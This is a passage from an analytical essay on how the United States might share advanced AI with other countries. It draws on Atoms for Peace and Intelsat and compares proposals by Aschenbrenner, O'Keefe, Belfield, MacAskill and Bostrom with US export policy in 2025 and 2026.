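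The Atoms for Peace offer was open to almost any friendly government that accepted the conditions, including many with little to give in return. The supplier could stop sending fuel and parts, and the IAEA could, under its statute, end its help to a country that broke the rules and withdraw the materials and equipment. In practice, it's hard to take a reactor back. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but India kept running the reactor until 2010.

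A supplier has more control over fuel. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel to the Indian power station at Tarapur for 30 years. In 1978 Congress required such customers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, and American deliveries soon ended. Congress knew about the 1963 agreement because it had gone through the procedure in the 1954 law, but a later Congress changed the terms. France took over the supply in 1982 and the station kept running, so the harm to India was limited, but the United States lost a customer.

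### Where the analogy with AI fails

Nuclear suppliers could share reactors while keeping the most dangerous equipment and knowledge to themselves. A power reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb. A country with a reactor still needs a weapon design and a plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium to make a bomb. The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) had a chapter on "safe" and "dangerous" activities, and the plan the United States then took to the UN would have put the dangerous ones, such as uranium mining, under an international agency.

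The peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology were never completely separate. David Lilienthal, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned the US delegates to the UN in 1947 that distinguishing between them was a fallacy, as Hewlett and Duncan recount. India's 1974 nuclear test supported his view. Still, dangerous uses of AI are much harder to separate from civilian ones. The weights that help a doctor choose a treatment may also help someone make a pathogen, and AI has no equivalent of an enrichment plant that a country could withhold. A narrow medical model would be safer to share, but it would lack the generality that would make AGI so valuable.

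Safeguards also work partly because nuclear material is a physical quantity. If a country removes plutonium from a store, inspectors can find that less remains than its records show. Copying model weights leaves the original file unchanged. Inspectors could count AI chips, but they couldn't learn from the count what the chips were computing.

The other big difference is how easily the giver can take the technology back. Canada had no practical way to switch off India's reactor, whereas a provider can end hosted access at once. A country can also store nuclear fuel in case supplies are cut off, but it can't store a hosted model's answers to future questions. If it lost access, it would need another provider with a comparable model, as India needed France. A plan that copied Atoms for Peace but offered hosted access instead of reactors would not give recipients technology they could keep.

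Britain also kept useful knowledge after the Americans stopped cooperating, because its scientists had worked on the wartime project. William Penney, who led the design of the first British bomb, had worked at Los Alamos, where the American bombs were designed. Allies who only used an AI model over the internet could try to imitate it through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs, but they would learn much less about how such a model is built.

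## Coalition plans that offer allies chips and models

In 2024, three writers proposed ways for the United States to share advanced AI with its allies and other countries that agreed to limit what they built. All three drew on nuclear history, but they differed on what to share. Aschenbrenner promised "peaceful benefits" without naming any. Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher, would let states choose from several kinds of help, including cash. Haydn Belfield, of the University of Cambridge, would in some cases let allies hold the model weights.

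### Aschenbrenner's two circles

"IV. The Project", a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, is mostly a forecast of a government AGI project. He expected one by 2027 or 2028 because he didn't believe the US government would leave a start-up in charge of superintelligence. He thought it would probably resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing more than nationalisation, perhaps as a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the big cloud providers. He wanted the computers built in the United States, and he expected the core research team to move to a secure site.

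Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* covers the alliance in two bullet points near the end. The inner circle would be democracies that develop superintelligence together, chosen for what they could contribute: Britain has Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea are important to the chip supply chain, and NATO members and other close allies have industry. Aschenbrenner was much vaguer about what they would receive. They would coordinate with the United States on safety and military questions and provide "helpful checks and balances" on the use of superintelligence. His model was the Quebec Agreement, which gave Britain a veto over the use of the atomic bomb, so he may have had a veto in mind, but he didn't say so. He also didn't say whether allies would hold the model weights. That seems unlikely, since he treated the theft of weights as a disaster that only government-grade security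 could prevent.

The wider circle could include non-democracies. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with these countries and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI they deployed, and accept restrictions on applications with both civilian and military uses. Aschenbrenner hoped this would weaken the incentive to race and bring many countries under a "US-led umbrella".

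The benefits might arrive late, since elsewhere in the chapter he expected companies to develop civilian applications "once the initial peril has passed", much as Boeing built bombers for the military before the 707 airliner. A country in the wider circle would therefore stop its own project at the start but receive most of the benefits after someone, presumably in Washington, judged that the danger was over. In a footnote he suggested open models a couple of years behind the best, which could come sooner and which recipients could keep.

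The United States could also back out more easily than its partners, since it could end access to a model in minutes, while a country that had disbanded its research teams would need years to rebuild them. Aschenbrenner listed the IAEA among his precedents but didn't propose a body that could hold Washington to its commitments. Washington might be deterred from breaking its promises because doing so would give other countries a reason to restart their projects, which he wanted to prevent. That deterrent would weaken as the American lead grew, because a restarted project would have less chance of catching up.

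He noted that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggested that the Senate confirm the new project's senior officials. Legislators who knew about a promise to allies would at least not break it by accident, as Congress did in 1946.

No such coalition exists yet. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared Aschenbrenner's forecasts with events up to May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones were holding up, but that the AI companies hadn't merged, Congress hadn't provided trillions of dollars, and the democracies hadn't formed a coordinated alliance. Some of Aschenbrenner's dates run to 2028, so the forecast could still come true.

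### Chips for Peace

A month after Aschenbrenner, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a framework that would require members to make three commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home, to share its benefits, and to keep chips and dangerous models away from states that did neither. O'Keefe meant the commitments to support each other. Sharing would compensate states for the cost of regulation, and the controls on chips would stop outsiders from undercutting members with looser rules.

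Under the regulatory commitment, every member would hold frontier AI developed or used on its territory to common safety standards. O'Keefe limited the standards to catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps someone engineer a pathogen, and left models without dangerous capabilities to national policy. Governments would monitor the largest providers of computing power to find out who was training frontier models. An international organisation would write the standards, and each state would put them into its own law. The organisation's experts would then carry out inspections, and members would assess one another, as governments do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

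The framework's leverage would come from its commitment on chips. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the advanced chip supply chain. Members would coordinate their export controls and could extend them to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights of risky models. A member that broke the rules could be expelled, which would end its access to frontier hardware and software.

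O'Keefe would require the states that gain most from frontier AI to pay for programmes that help others, especially members in the Global South. The recipients would help design the programmes from the start. They might choose subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting a model to local needs, computers reserved for running models, training for their own people, or cash. He thought the offers would have to be ambitious because many in the Global South feel the IAEA's equivalent programmes fell short, and because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

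The consequences for a poor member that broke the safety rules are much clearer than those for a rich member that stopped paying. Countries that only received help would have no way to retaliate. O'Keefe wanted procedures to restrain "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", but he was discussing export controls and didn't specify the procedures. He also acknowledged that arms control bodies have persistent funding problems.

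O'Keefe's main worry was the opposite case, in which a recipient takes chips or weights and then leaves the agreement. He concluded that sharing must remain safe even if a recipient defects. The obvious solution is to share only things the giver can revoke, such as hosted access, but that would also make it easy for the giver to defect. O'Keefe noted that nobody had yet designed a sharing scheme that empowered recipients and was safe if they left. A scheme that was also safe if the giver left would be harder to design.

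Membership would be open to most states willing to accept the package. O'Keefe did not decide whether to admit only democracies, but he saw a practical reason not to. If China built an independent chip industry, it could supply the countries the coalition excluded, so the threat of expulsion would be much weaker unless China were also a member.

He also doubted the framework would suit a world where governments ran their own AGI projects. He thought it worked best if private companies did most frontier development and governments regulated them in good faith. Asking a state to regulate its own project, he thought, could be harder. If the United States had followed the USCC's recommendation, the same government would have been both the coalition's main donor and the developer most in need of inspection.

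### Belfield's allied partnership and chip agreement

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in September 2024 and posted in July 2025, proposes three new institutions. An International AI Agency would set safeguards, monitor whether countries followed them and promote access to AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would limit who could buy the most advanced chips. A government project, run as a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies, would train the frontier models.

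The chip agreement copies a rule in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. NPT members may not export nuclear material to countries that haven't accepted IAEA safeguards. Under Belfield's agreement, members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that the new agency had found to be complying with its rules. Other countries could apply to resume buying once they complied. For this to work, only the few places that the chip supply chain runs through would need to take part. The rule would barely affect ordinary buyers, since it covers roughly one in 400,000 chips made.

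Installed chips are hard to take back, but Belfield argued that suppliers wouldn't need to, because chips become outdated so fast that a country that can't buy the next generation soon falls behind. Countries would therefore have a new incentive to comply every year or two, but even those that followed the rules faithfully would remain dependent on their suppliers.

Belfield also described hardware that would give a supplier some control over chips it had already sold. With remote enforcement, a chip would slow down or stop unless its digital certificate was regularly renewed. He meant this as a defence against smuggling, but if suppliers built it into every exported chip, a data centre in an allied country would become almost as easy to switch off as a hosted model. Under another mechanism, multiparty control, chips would start a large training run only after several parties had approved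 it cryptographically, which Belfield compared to distributing a veto. If allies held some of the keys, the United States couldn't start a run on those chips without their approval. He didn't specify who would hold the keys.

His model for the partnership is the F-35 fighter programme, which allies joined in three tiers according to how much they paid. A country's tier determined how much technology it received and how early it got its aircraft. The AI version would include European democracies, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, along with companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI. The founding governments would agree on the structure and funding of a pilot project, and might admit only countries that had joined the chip agreement. The data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them.

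Belfield considered several ways of sharing decisions, including consensus and majority voting, but thought they risked deadlock or the US being outvoted. He expected the US government to be the main decision-maker and the allies to be "notified or consulted". The US would also get the most access and the largest share of the benefits.

Even so, allies in Belfield's plan could receive more than Aschenbrenner or O'Keefe clearly offered. In one version, users in member countries would reach the model through the project's API. In another, the project would securely deliver the weights to licensed companies or public bodies in each country, which could adapt the model and offer it domestically. Belfield compared this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships reactor fuel to power stations. Inspectors would check that licensees didn't copy the model or retrain it in dangerous ways. The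 project could also pass its older chips to the licensees after moving to the next generation.

If Washington then changed its mind about sharing, allies with only API access would lose the model immediately, while a licensee with the weights and its own computers would have time to find another supplier, at least if the chips had no remote enforcement.

Allies would also have some ways to discourage the United States from changing its mind. Belfield would begin with a pilot and ask members to fund each larger cluster separately, about every one to two years, so the project would continue to depend on their money and goodwill. Allies could also threaten to build without the Americans. Belfield imagined a rival project with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. The European Commission was then reportedly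 considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which could have provided initial funding.

Belfield admitted that a country might not dare to withhold machines that an American project needed. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defence against China, and he doubted that they could replace that protection. He also acknowledged that he had no answer for countries outside the alliance. He gave moral reasons for including the Global South, but noted that many international agreements are deals, and that researchers still had to work out what those countries could bargain with.

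Belfield thought an allied project would be better than a private or purely national one in most respects, but he ranked it last on feasibility. That ranking is plausible because, as he acknowledged, the US government might not want to share.

### What Washington offered instead

Governments have not set up any of these institutions. Instead, the US executive branch has set American policy on sharing chips and AI with partners, and has changed it several times since the start of 2025.

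In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced American chips. The tiers resembled Aschenbrenner's circles, but American officials set them without negotiating an alliance with partners. In May, before enforcement began, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, argued that any replacement should keep some form of tiers, treat India, Israel and Poland better, and use chips as leverage for deals with countries that might side with either Washington or Beijing.

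The new administration preferred to promote sales. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support exports of complete American AI systems. The department opened applications for the American AI Exports Program in April 2026. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and "sometimes marred by confusion".

Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), groups of companies put together packages with five layers: hardware or cloud services, data systems, models, security, and applications for fields such as healthcare or farming. An American company must lead each group. The model's owner must normally be at least 51 percent American, and officials look for hardware with at least 51 percent American content. In exceptional cases a foreign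 company can supply the model or most of the hardware, but only in a package for its own country.

In return, the US government may present the package to foreign buyers, give priority to its export licence applications, and refer it to federal lenders. It doesn't guarantee a licence, financing or a sale. It makes these limited commitments to the American sellers, and the call for proposals describes partner countries as "target markets". Those countries have no seat on any body that decides what they may receive. Qualifying doesn't require their governments to regulate frontier AI, as joining Chips for Peace would, so it is much easier.

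Consortia may include open-weight models in their packages unless a company from a country of concern, such as China, developed them. A buyer could keep running such a model without American permission. But the rules let the consortium choose the models, and many packages will probably depend on models and cloud services that American companies host.

Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia under the programme's new name, the American SI Exports Program. One package comes from the software company Salesforce, which will sell AI agents that run on its cloud platform (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). American commercial diplomats will offer the packages abroad from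 a "menu". A second phase, for companies pursuing a single foreign deal, opened for applications on 30 November.

It isn't clear that partners gain much from the AI Exports Program that they couldn't have bought already. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. If they are right about the deals, the programme adds little to ordinary commerce beyond American diplomatic involvement and some paperwork.

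The State Department leads Pax Silica, a grouping of countries involved in the AI supply chain that looks more like an alliance. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), a favourable account, reports that Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January. In August the department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Faster trade is useful to members, but it does not give them a share in building frontier models or guarantee that they can use them.

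### The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips

On the day the Commerce Department named the 33 consortia, it also filed a rule that made it harder for several partners to buy chips. The rule targeted a gap in the export controls, described by the USCC in 2024, that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres.

Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters need a licence to supply chips to overseas data centres that remotely provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any other place under an American arms embargo. Data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers. The Bureau exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

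The Bureau also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Bureau warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, a lower status in the export control system, or new licence requirements.

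The Bureau made the change without prior notice or public comment, which matters to any country thinking of relying on American supply. The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives 16 November as the filing date and 19 November as the date the change took effect. Companies with sales under way got 90 days to obtain licences, as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The change requires licences but doesn't ban sales, and diversion is a real problem. Johnson noted reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, some of whose chips may have gone to China.

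Belfield's chip agreement would use the same leverage, but the International AI Agency would decide whether a country had broken the rules, not American officials as under the November rule. The Agency would use safeguards that the country already knew. According to the Bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, so even the department that promotes AI exports to partners may not control the terms of those exports.

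The rule also treats companies in the same country differently. The new licence requirement for the five countries doesn't apply to chips for companies with American headquarters or an American parent, as long as the exporter reports the sales. A Malaysian company needs a licence to buy chips for its data centre in Johor, while an American company there doesn't. Malaysian firms can still rent computing power from the American company instead of owning the chips.

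### Patronage, and the case for accepting it

That example supports the main criticism of coalition plans, which is that they amount to patronage. A patron hands out favours in exchange for loyalty, and the client has no right to them. Generous sharing can increase the patron's power, because the more a country builds on the patron's technology, the harder it would be to leave. Belfield expected critics to make a related complaint about his chip agreement, that it unfairly divides states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. Critics already say this about the NPT.

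Critics can cite American policy documents. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the government to help partners get useful AI applications "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", meaning computing power for frontier AI that a country controls itself. It also recommended safeguards to ensure that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia didn't overtake America in computing power. The export programme's stated aims include reducing the world's dependence on AI from America's adversaries, but not its dependence on America. When applications opened, William Kimmitt, head of the International Trade Administration, said he hoped the world's AI infrastructure would be "built on American technology, standards, and values".

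None of this proves bad faith. A seller normally wants customers to keep buying, and a hospital that gets a good diagnostic tool benefits whatever the seller's motives. The objection is that a country which gave up on its own computers because American applications were good enough would have little to fall back on if Washington later changed the terms.

Defenders reply that most countries can't have the independence that critics compare membership with. Belfield expected a frontier training cluster to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030, more than nearly any government could afford alone. Countries outside a coalition would still face American export controls, which already apply worldwide, and his agreement would at least set out how they could regain access. They would also face the dangers of badly made AI, whether or not they had any influence over the rules. Members would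 at least get some use of the technology and a chance to be heard.

This seems right for countries with no realistic prospect of building frontier AI, as long as joining doesn't require them to give up what they would need if the arrangement ended. A government can use American models while keeping its own researchers, some computers and a second supplier. O'Keefe's conditions meet this requirement, because regulating dangerous AI makes a country safer even if the benefits stop. Aschenbrenner's wider circle is a worse deal, because a country would have to abandon its own superintelligence project, the hardest thing to rebuild, in return for benefits that the United States hadn't yet specified.

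The reply is weaker for countries that could be part of a serious rival project, such as the Netherlands, France or Japan, because they have more to give up. They are also best placed to insist on model weights and chips instead of API access.

Other countries can get some bargaining power from having a Chinese alternative. The Commerce Department favours export proposals for markets where American help could persuade buyers to choose American technology over a rival's, so a government that keeps both options open may get a better American offer. But a country whose data centres rent chips to Chinese companies now risks losing the American chips.

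## An AGI project built like Intelsat, and the alternative of selling shares

Under the coalition plans of 2024, partners would mostly use American technology on terms that Washington could change. The United States gave its partners more in the 1960s, when it founded Intelsat, an international communications satellite organisation whose other members owned part of the system and voted on how to run it. The philosopher Will MacAskill has proposed building AGI in a similar way. A rival proposal would leave AGI to companies and let foreigners buy shares in them.

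### How Intelsat divided ownership, votes and use

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe Intelsat's origins in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. One suggestion was a worldwide system of communications satellites, because the Americans led in that field. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build the system with other countries. Officials wanted to reach poorer countries and win them over from the Soviet Union, and they feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise serve only rich ones.

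The United States didn't need foreign help with the technology. Comsat raised $200 million by selling shares and had ordered Intelsat's first satellite before other governments signed anything. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they couldn't, and negotiated the best terms they could get.

The agreements opened for signature in August 1964, with 19 countries on the original list. Each government, or a telecommunications body it chose, would pay a fixed percentage of the estimated $200 million cost. This quota also set the member's share of ownership, votes and income. HMSO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the official British text, lists 61% for the United States, 8.4% for Britain, 6.1% each for France and West Germany, and 0.05% for Vatican City. (MacAskill and Hadshar give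 the American figure as 60.1%, probably a slip.) The quotas came from estimates of telephone traffic, which favoured the United States, partly because they included long-distance calls to places such as Hawaii.

The governing committee tried to reach unanimous decisions. When it couldn't, a majority of votes settled ordinary matters, and the American representative held a majority alone. For 14 kinds of decision, including budgets, user charges and the type of satellite, the winning side needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member held. The United States therefore needed 12.5 points of support from other members, and no such decision could pass without its votes. The European members held 30.5 points and Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5, so a united Europe could block these decisions. But on the satellites for global coverage, and on some budgets, contracts and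 launches, the 12.5-point requirement fell to 8.5 after 60 days without agreement. The United States could then proceed with the support of those three countries and no European members.

A country could use the satellites without owning a share of them. It needed a ground station, which the committee approved mainly on technical grounds, and it paid for the capacity it used. The charge covered running costs and a return on capital, which the owners divided according to their quotas. But owners had some advantage, because the committee gave "due consideration" to quotas when it allotted capacity.

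Members also received the inventions and technical data that came out of the work, and could use them royalty-free to build the system. The agreement excluded only inventions and data related to launchers, since a rocket that puts a satellite into orbit can also carry a nuclear warhead.

### How American control shrank

Any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, could apply to join Intelsat. The Philippines did so in November 1966 through a national satellite company, according to the Philippine Supreme Court E-Library's copy of the *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964). Each new member reduced the founders' quotas in proportion, but newcomers together could hold no more than 17%, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%.

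These terms were temporary. The 1964 agreement obliged the United States to call a conference on permanent ones, and everyone expected the Europeans to have a stronger bargaining position by then because the American technical lead would shrink. MacAskill and Hadshar see this as a trade in which the United States gave up later influence in return for a quick agreement and control over the early choices it cared about most, above all the type of satellite. It wanted satellites that stay above a fixed point on the equator, because these work with cheaper ground stations.

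Negotiations on Intelsat's permanent agreements began in 1969, the year it achieved worldwide coverage. The agreements capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and required Comsat to hand over management by 1979. They came into force on 12 February 1973, after two-thirds of the member states had accepted them. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* records that these states also had to hold two-thirds of the quotas. The other members therefore couldn't have imposed the new terms on the United States, which kept its promise to renegotiate and accepted a smaller role.

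Satellite communication gave Washington an unusual reason to keep its promises, so this does not prove that it keeps them whenever partners own a share. A telephone link needs a station at both ends, so cutting off Brazil would also have cut Americans off from Brazil. The United States also needed other countries to reserve radio frequencies for satellites, which they decided in a body where each country had one vote. It could run an AI model without cooperation from the people it stopped serving.

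Intelsat's rules required it to charge the same prices everywhere, so poorer countries benefited when competition lowered prices in rich markets. By the 1990s the Cold War was over and the rich countries had fibre-optic cables and regional satellites. They lost interest in the arrangement, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

### MacAskill's version for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" and includes a draft treaty in plain English. The project would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose companies are essential to the chip supply chain. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip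 factories, to improve the chance that China will join later, but Taiwan could invest under the name Chinese Taipei.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would agree not to train models with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations unless the project approved and could check that the model couldn't automate AI research. Under MacAskill's demanding definition of AGI, an AI system would have to do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. An expert committee would rule on doubtful cases.

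The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the eight other founders 15% between them. The project would sell another 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. The last 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that had not trained models above the limit without permission or attacked members. Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. MacAskill thinks the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. At that scale, the eight other founders would together invest about $150 billion.

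Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone, as it could in the early Intelsat. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include what values to train into the model, when to deploy it, whether to release the weights and which countries are in good standing.

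Forethought's draft treaty leaves out that second condition, and the omission could be serious, because companies and individuals would get no votes with their shares. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could take every major decision by itself. The countries that promised to fund the project would have no veto. This would defeat the purpose of the design, which, according to the overview in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day.

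Half of the project's computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. MacAskill worried that the United States might seize the data centres once AGI existed, so his plan gives the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches for the centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and split them so that two-thirds of the founders must agree to unlock them.

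Neither safeguard is in the draft treaty. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill concedes that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for" the kill switches. He relays a milder suggestion from the researcher Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its own. Doing so would slow the project, but the American chips would keep running.

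### What members and outsiders would get

All countries in good standing could buy API access to whichever models the project chose to offer, and could trade in products made with AI. They would receive part of the profits and a "fair share" of newly valuable resources, which the draft doesn't define. Members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty or to persecute people on their soil. A country that lost its good standing would lose these benefits and protections, and members would stop trading with it in anything related to AI.

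Members would also get profits in proportion to their investment, a say in decisions, and the ability to buy frontier chips, which the draft defines as Nvidia's H100 or better. If only members could buy such chips, outsiders might end up with less computing power than they can buy now. Outsiders would also be giving up frontier training, in return for hosted access and money.

The payments would depend on the project's profits. If it made $1 trillion in a year and paid all of it out, the reserved 10% would be worth $100 billion. The plan divides half of this equally among countries and half by population. With 190 countries in good standing, each would receive about $263 million from the first half, and the second half would provide roughly $6 per person. This might be transformative for a very small state, but it would be a modest sum for Nigeria or Indonesia, especially if AI had meanwhile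 damaged industries that employed many people.

The project would own the models and other intellectual property, and the weights would stay secret unless two-thirds of the votes favoured release. Members wouldn't receive a copy of the model or the methods used to train it. This is a big change from the real Intelsat, whose members received the technical data for everything except the rockets. In their earlier paper, MacAskill and Hadshar suggested that a small group of founders might get full technological access, but the draft treaty doesn't include this, and it doesn't give founders better use of the models than outsiders. Britain, for example, would help to pay for AGI and vote on when to deploy it, but it would buy access to the model on much the same terms as a country that had paid nothing.

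The obvious justification for the secrecy is the risk of theft. A commenter in an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that even a restricted project would find it "hard, if not impossible" to keep the technology from spreading with several countries involved, and that this alone might make the project undesirable. MacAskill lists the same worry among the drawbacks of his plan, though splitting the weights might help prevent theft from any one country.

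### Why he expects more sharing, and what he doubts

MacAskill lists a greater chance of a formal benefit-sharing agreement among the advantages of an international project over an American one. He doesn't argue for this at length, but his other reasons suggest why he believes it. He wants outsiders to benefit so that they have less reason to race, steal model weights or cut corners on safety.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes the same point about a more extreme case. If AI systems rapidly improved their successors, the first project to build AGI might become powerful enough to be, in effect, a world government. Other countries could foresee this and bomb the data centres. The note concludes that these countries would need major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

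A purely American project would have the same reason to reassure its rivals, so this part of the argument doesn't distinguish the two. But an international project can't begin until several governments have agreed in writing who gets what, and some of them would have leverage. MacAskill imagines the Netherlands or Japan refusing to supply chipmaking equipment, or allies starting their own programme, as Europeans set up Airbus to compete with Boeing. The founders would therefore probably get a written promise. Other countries would have no part in writing the treaty, so their 10% would depend on the founders' fear of them or sense of fairness. MacAskill accepts that his group of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything.

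He is tentative about the idea. He worries that the project could make slow and incompetent decisions, and that it could concentrate more power than well-regulated companies would have. In Forethought's newsletter version, he says he has become more hesitant since he first wrote the plan. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems do what people want. Forethought doesn't currently plan to take the work further.

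The timing of the renegotiation is another weak point. MacAskill copies Intelsat's interim stage and proposes permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. The Intelsat renegotiation reduced American power because the American lead was shrinking. AGI might widen that lead, and the partners would then be seeking a better deal when the United States needed them least. MacAskill and Hadshar recognised in 2025 that a country growing more dominant would be less willing to trade away later influence.

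### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes a model much closer to what already exists. Private companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy their shares. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell. The government could also partner with a company, but it wouldn't have to own, fund or direct anything, so the basic model is an alternative to a government AGI project.

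Bostrom describes one version in which a single American firm, "AGI Corp", lists on the stock exchange and the government helps it get ahead of its competitors. Ordinary shares carry one vote each, and anyone in the world can buy them. Other classes carry 10 or 1,000 votes per share, and the company might offer these only to citizens of countries that accept common rules on responsible AI. Rival powers may invest too, perhaps with a cap of 20% for any one country. In another version, several such companies compete, which is closer to the present situation.

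Bostrom argues that selling shares would be fairer than nationalisation, because an American state project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Share ownership worldwide scores about 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96.

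The gap is small, and people who own no shares would get nothing directly from either arrangement, whereas MacAskill's plan reserves money for every country in good standing, whether or not it invests. Bostrom answers that governments, charities and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) could buy shares on behalf of the poor, and that taxes would spread the gains further. But a government that can't afford many shares now would get little later, and most of the tax would go to the country where the company is based. Bostrom acknowledges that other countries might prefer an Intelsat design for this reason.

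Readers raised other objections when the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong. One had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because he didn't want to encourage a new AI lab. He said the model legitimises enormous gains for founders and early investors who, in his view, made the world less safe. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating the gains of people who invested under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax the largest fortunes more heavily. Another reader pointed out that private individuals find it hard to buy significant stakes in AGI companies. When Bostrom wrote, Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded, but OpenAI and Anthropic weren't, so most people could invest in those two only through companies that had stakes in them.

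A third asked whether the model could work in China, where investors have weaker legal protection. Bostrom answered that if foreign shareholders in a Chinese company couldn't rely on their rights, the arrangement wouldn't count as Open Global Investment. By that definition, the model suits few of the countries that could build AGI.

Forethought's more basic objection to private control is that corporate governance wasn't designed to handle political power. If AGI conferred such power, it would pass to a chief executive or the largest shareholders. Bostrom thinks a regulated company has an advantage here, because both the company and the government would have to approve a dangerous step, whereas a state project would need only the government's approval. But the host government would still be one of the two approving parties in his model, and foreigners can't vote in its elections.

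### Income without use

A shareholder in AGI Corp would receive any dividends and could sell the shares at a gain if their price rose. Most shares would also carry votes on who sits on the board. Owning shares would not include a right to use the company's models, see the weights or learn how the engineers built them.

The company would choose its customers, and the host government could overrule it. Bostrom thinks the United States might well restrict sales of AI abroad on security grounds. It might even keep the best models from its own citizens.

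Suppose a Kenyan pension fund owned part of AGI Corp and the US government barred sales to Kenya. The fund would still receive dividends, though they might be a little smaller because the company had lost customers. Kenyan hospitals would lose access to the model. The dividends wouldn't buy a replacement if nobody else made a comparable one, and foreign competitors that could still use the model might put Kenyan firms out of business.

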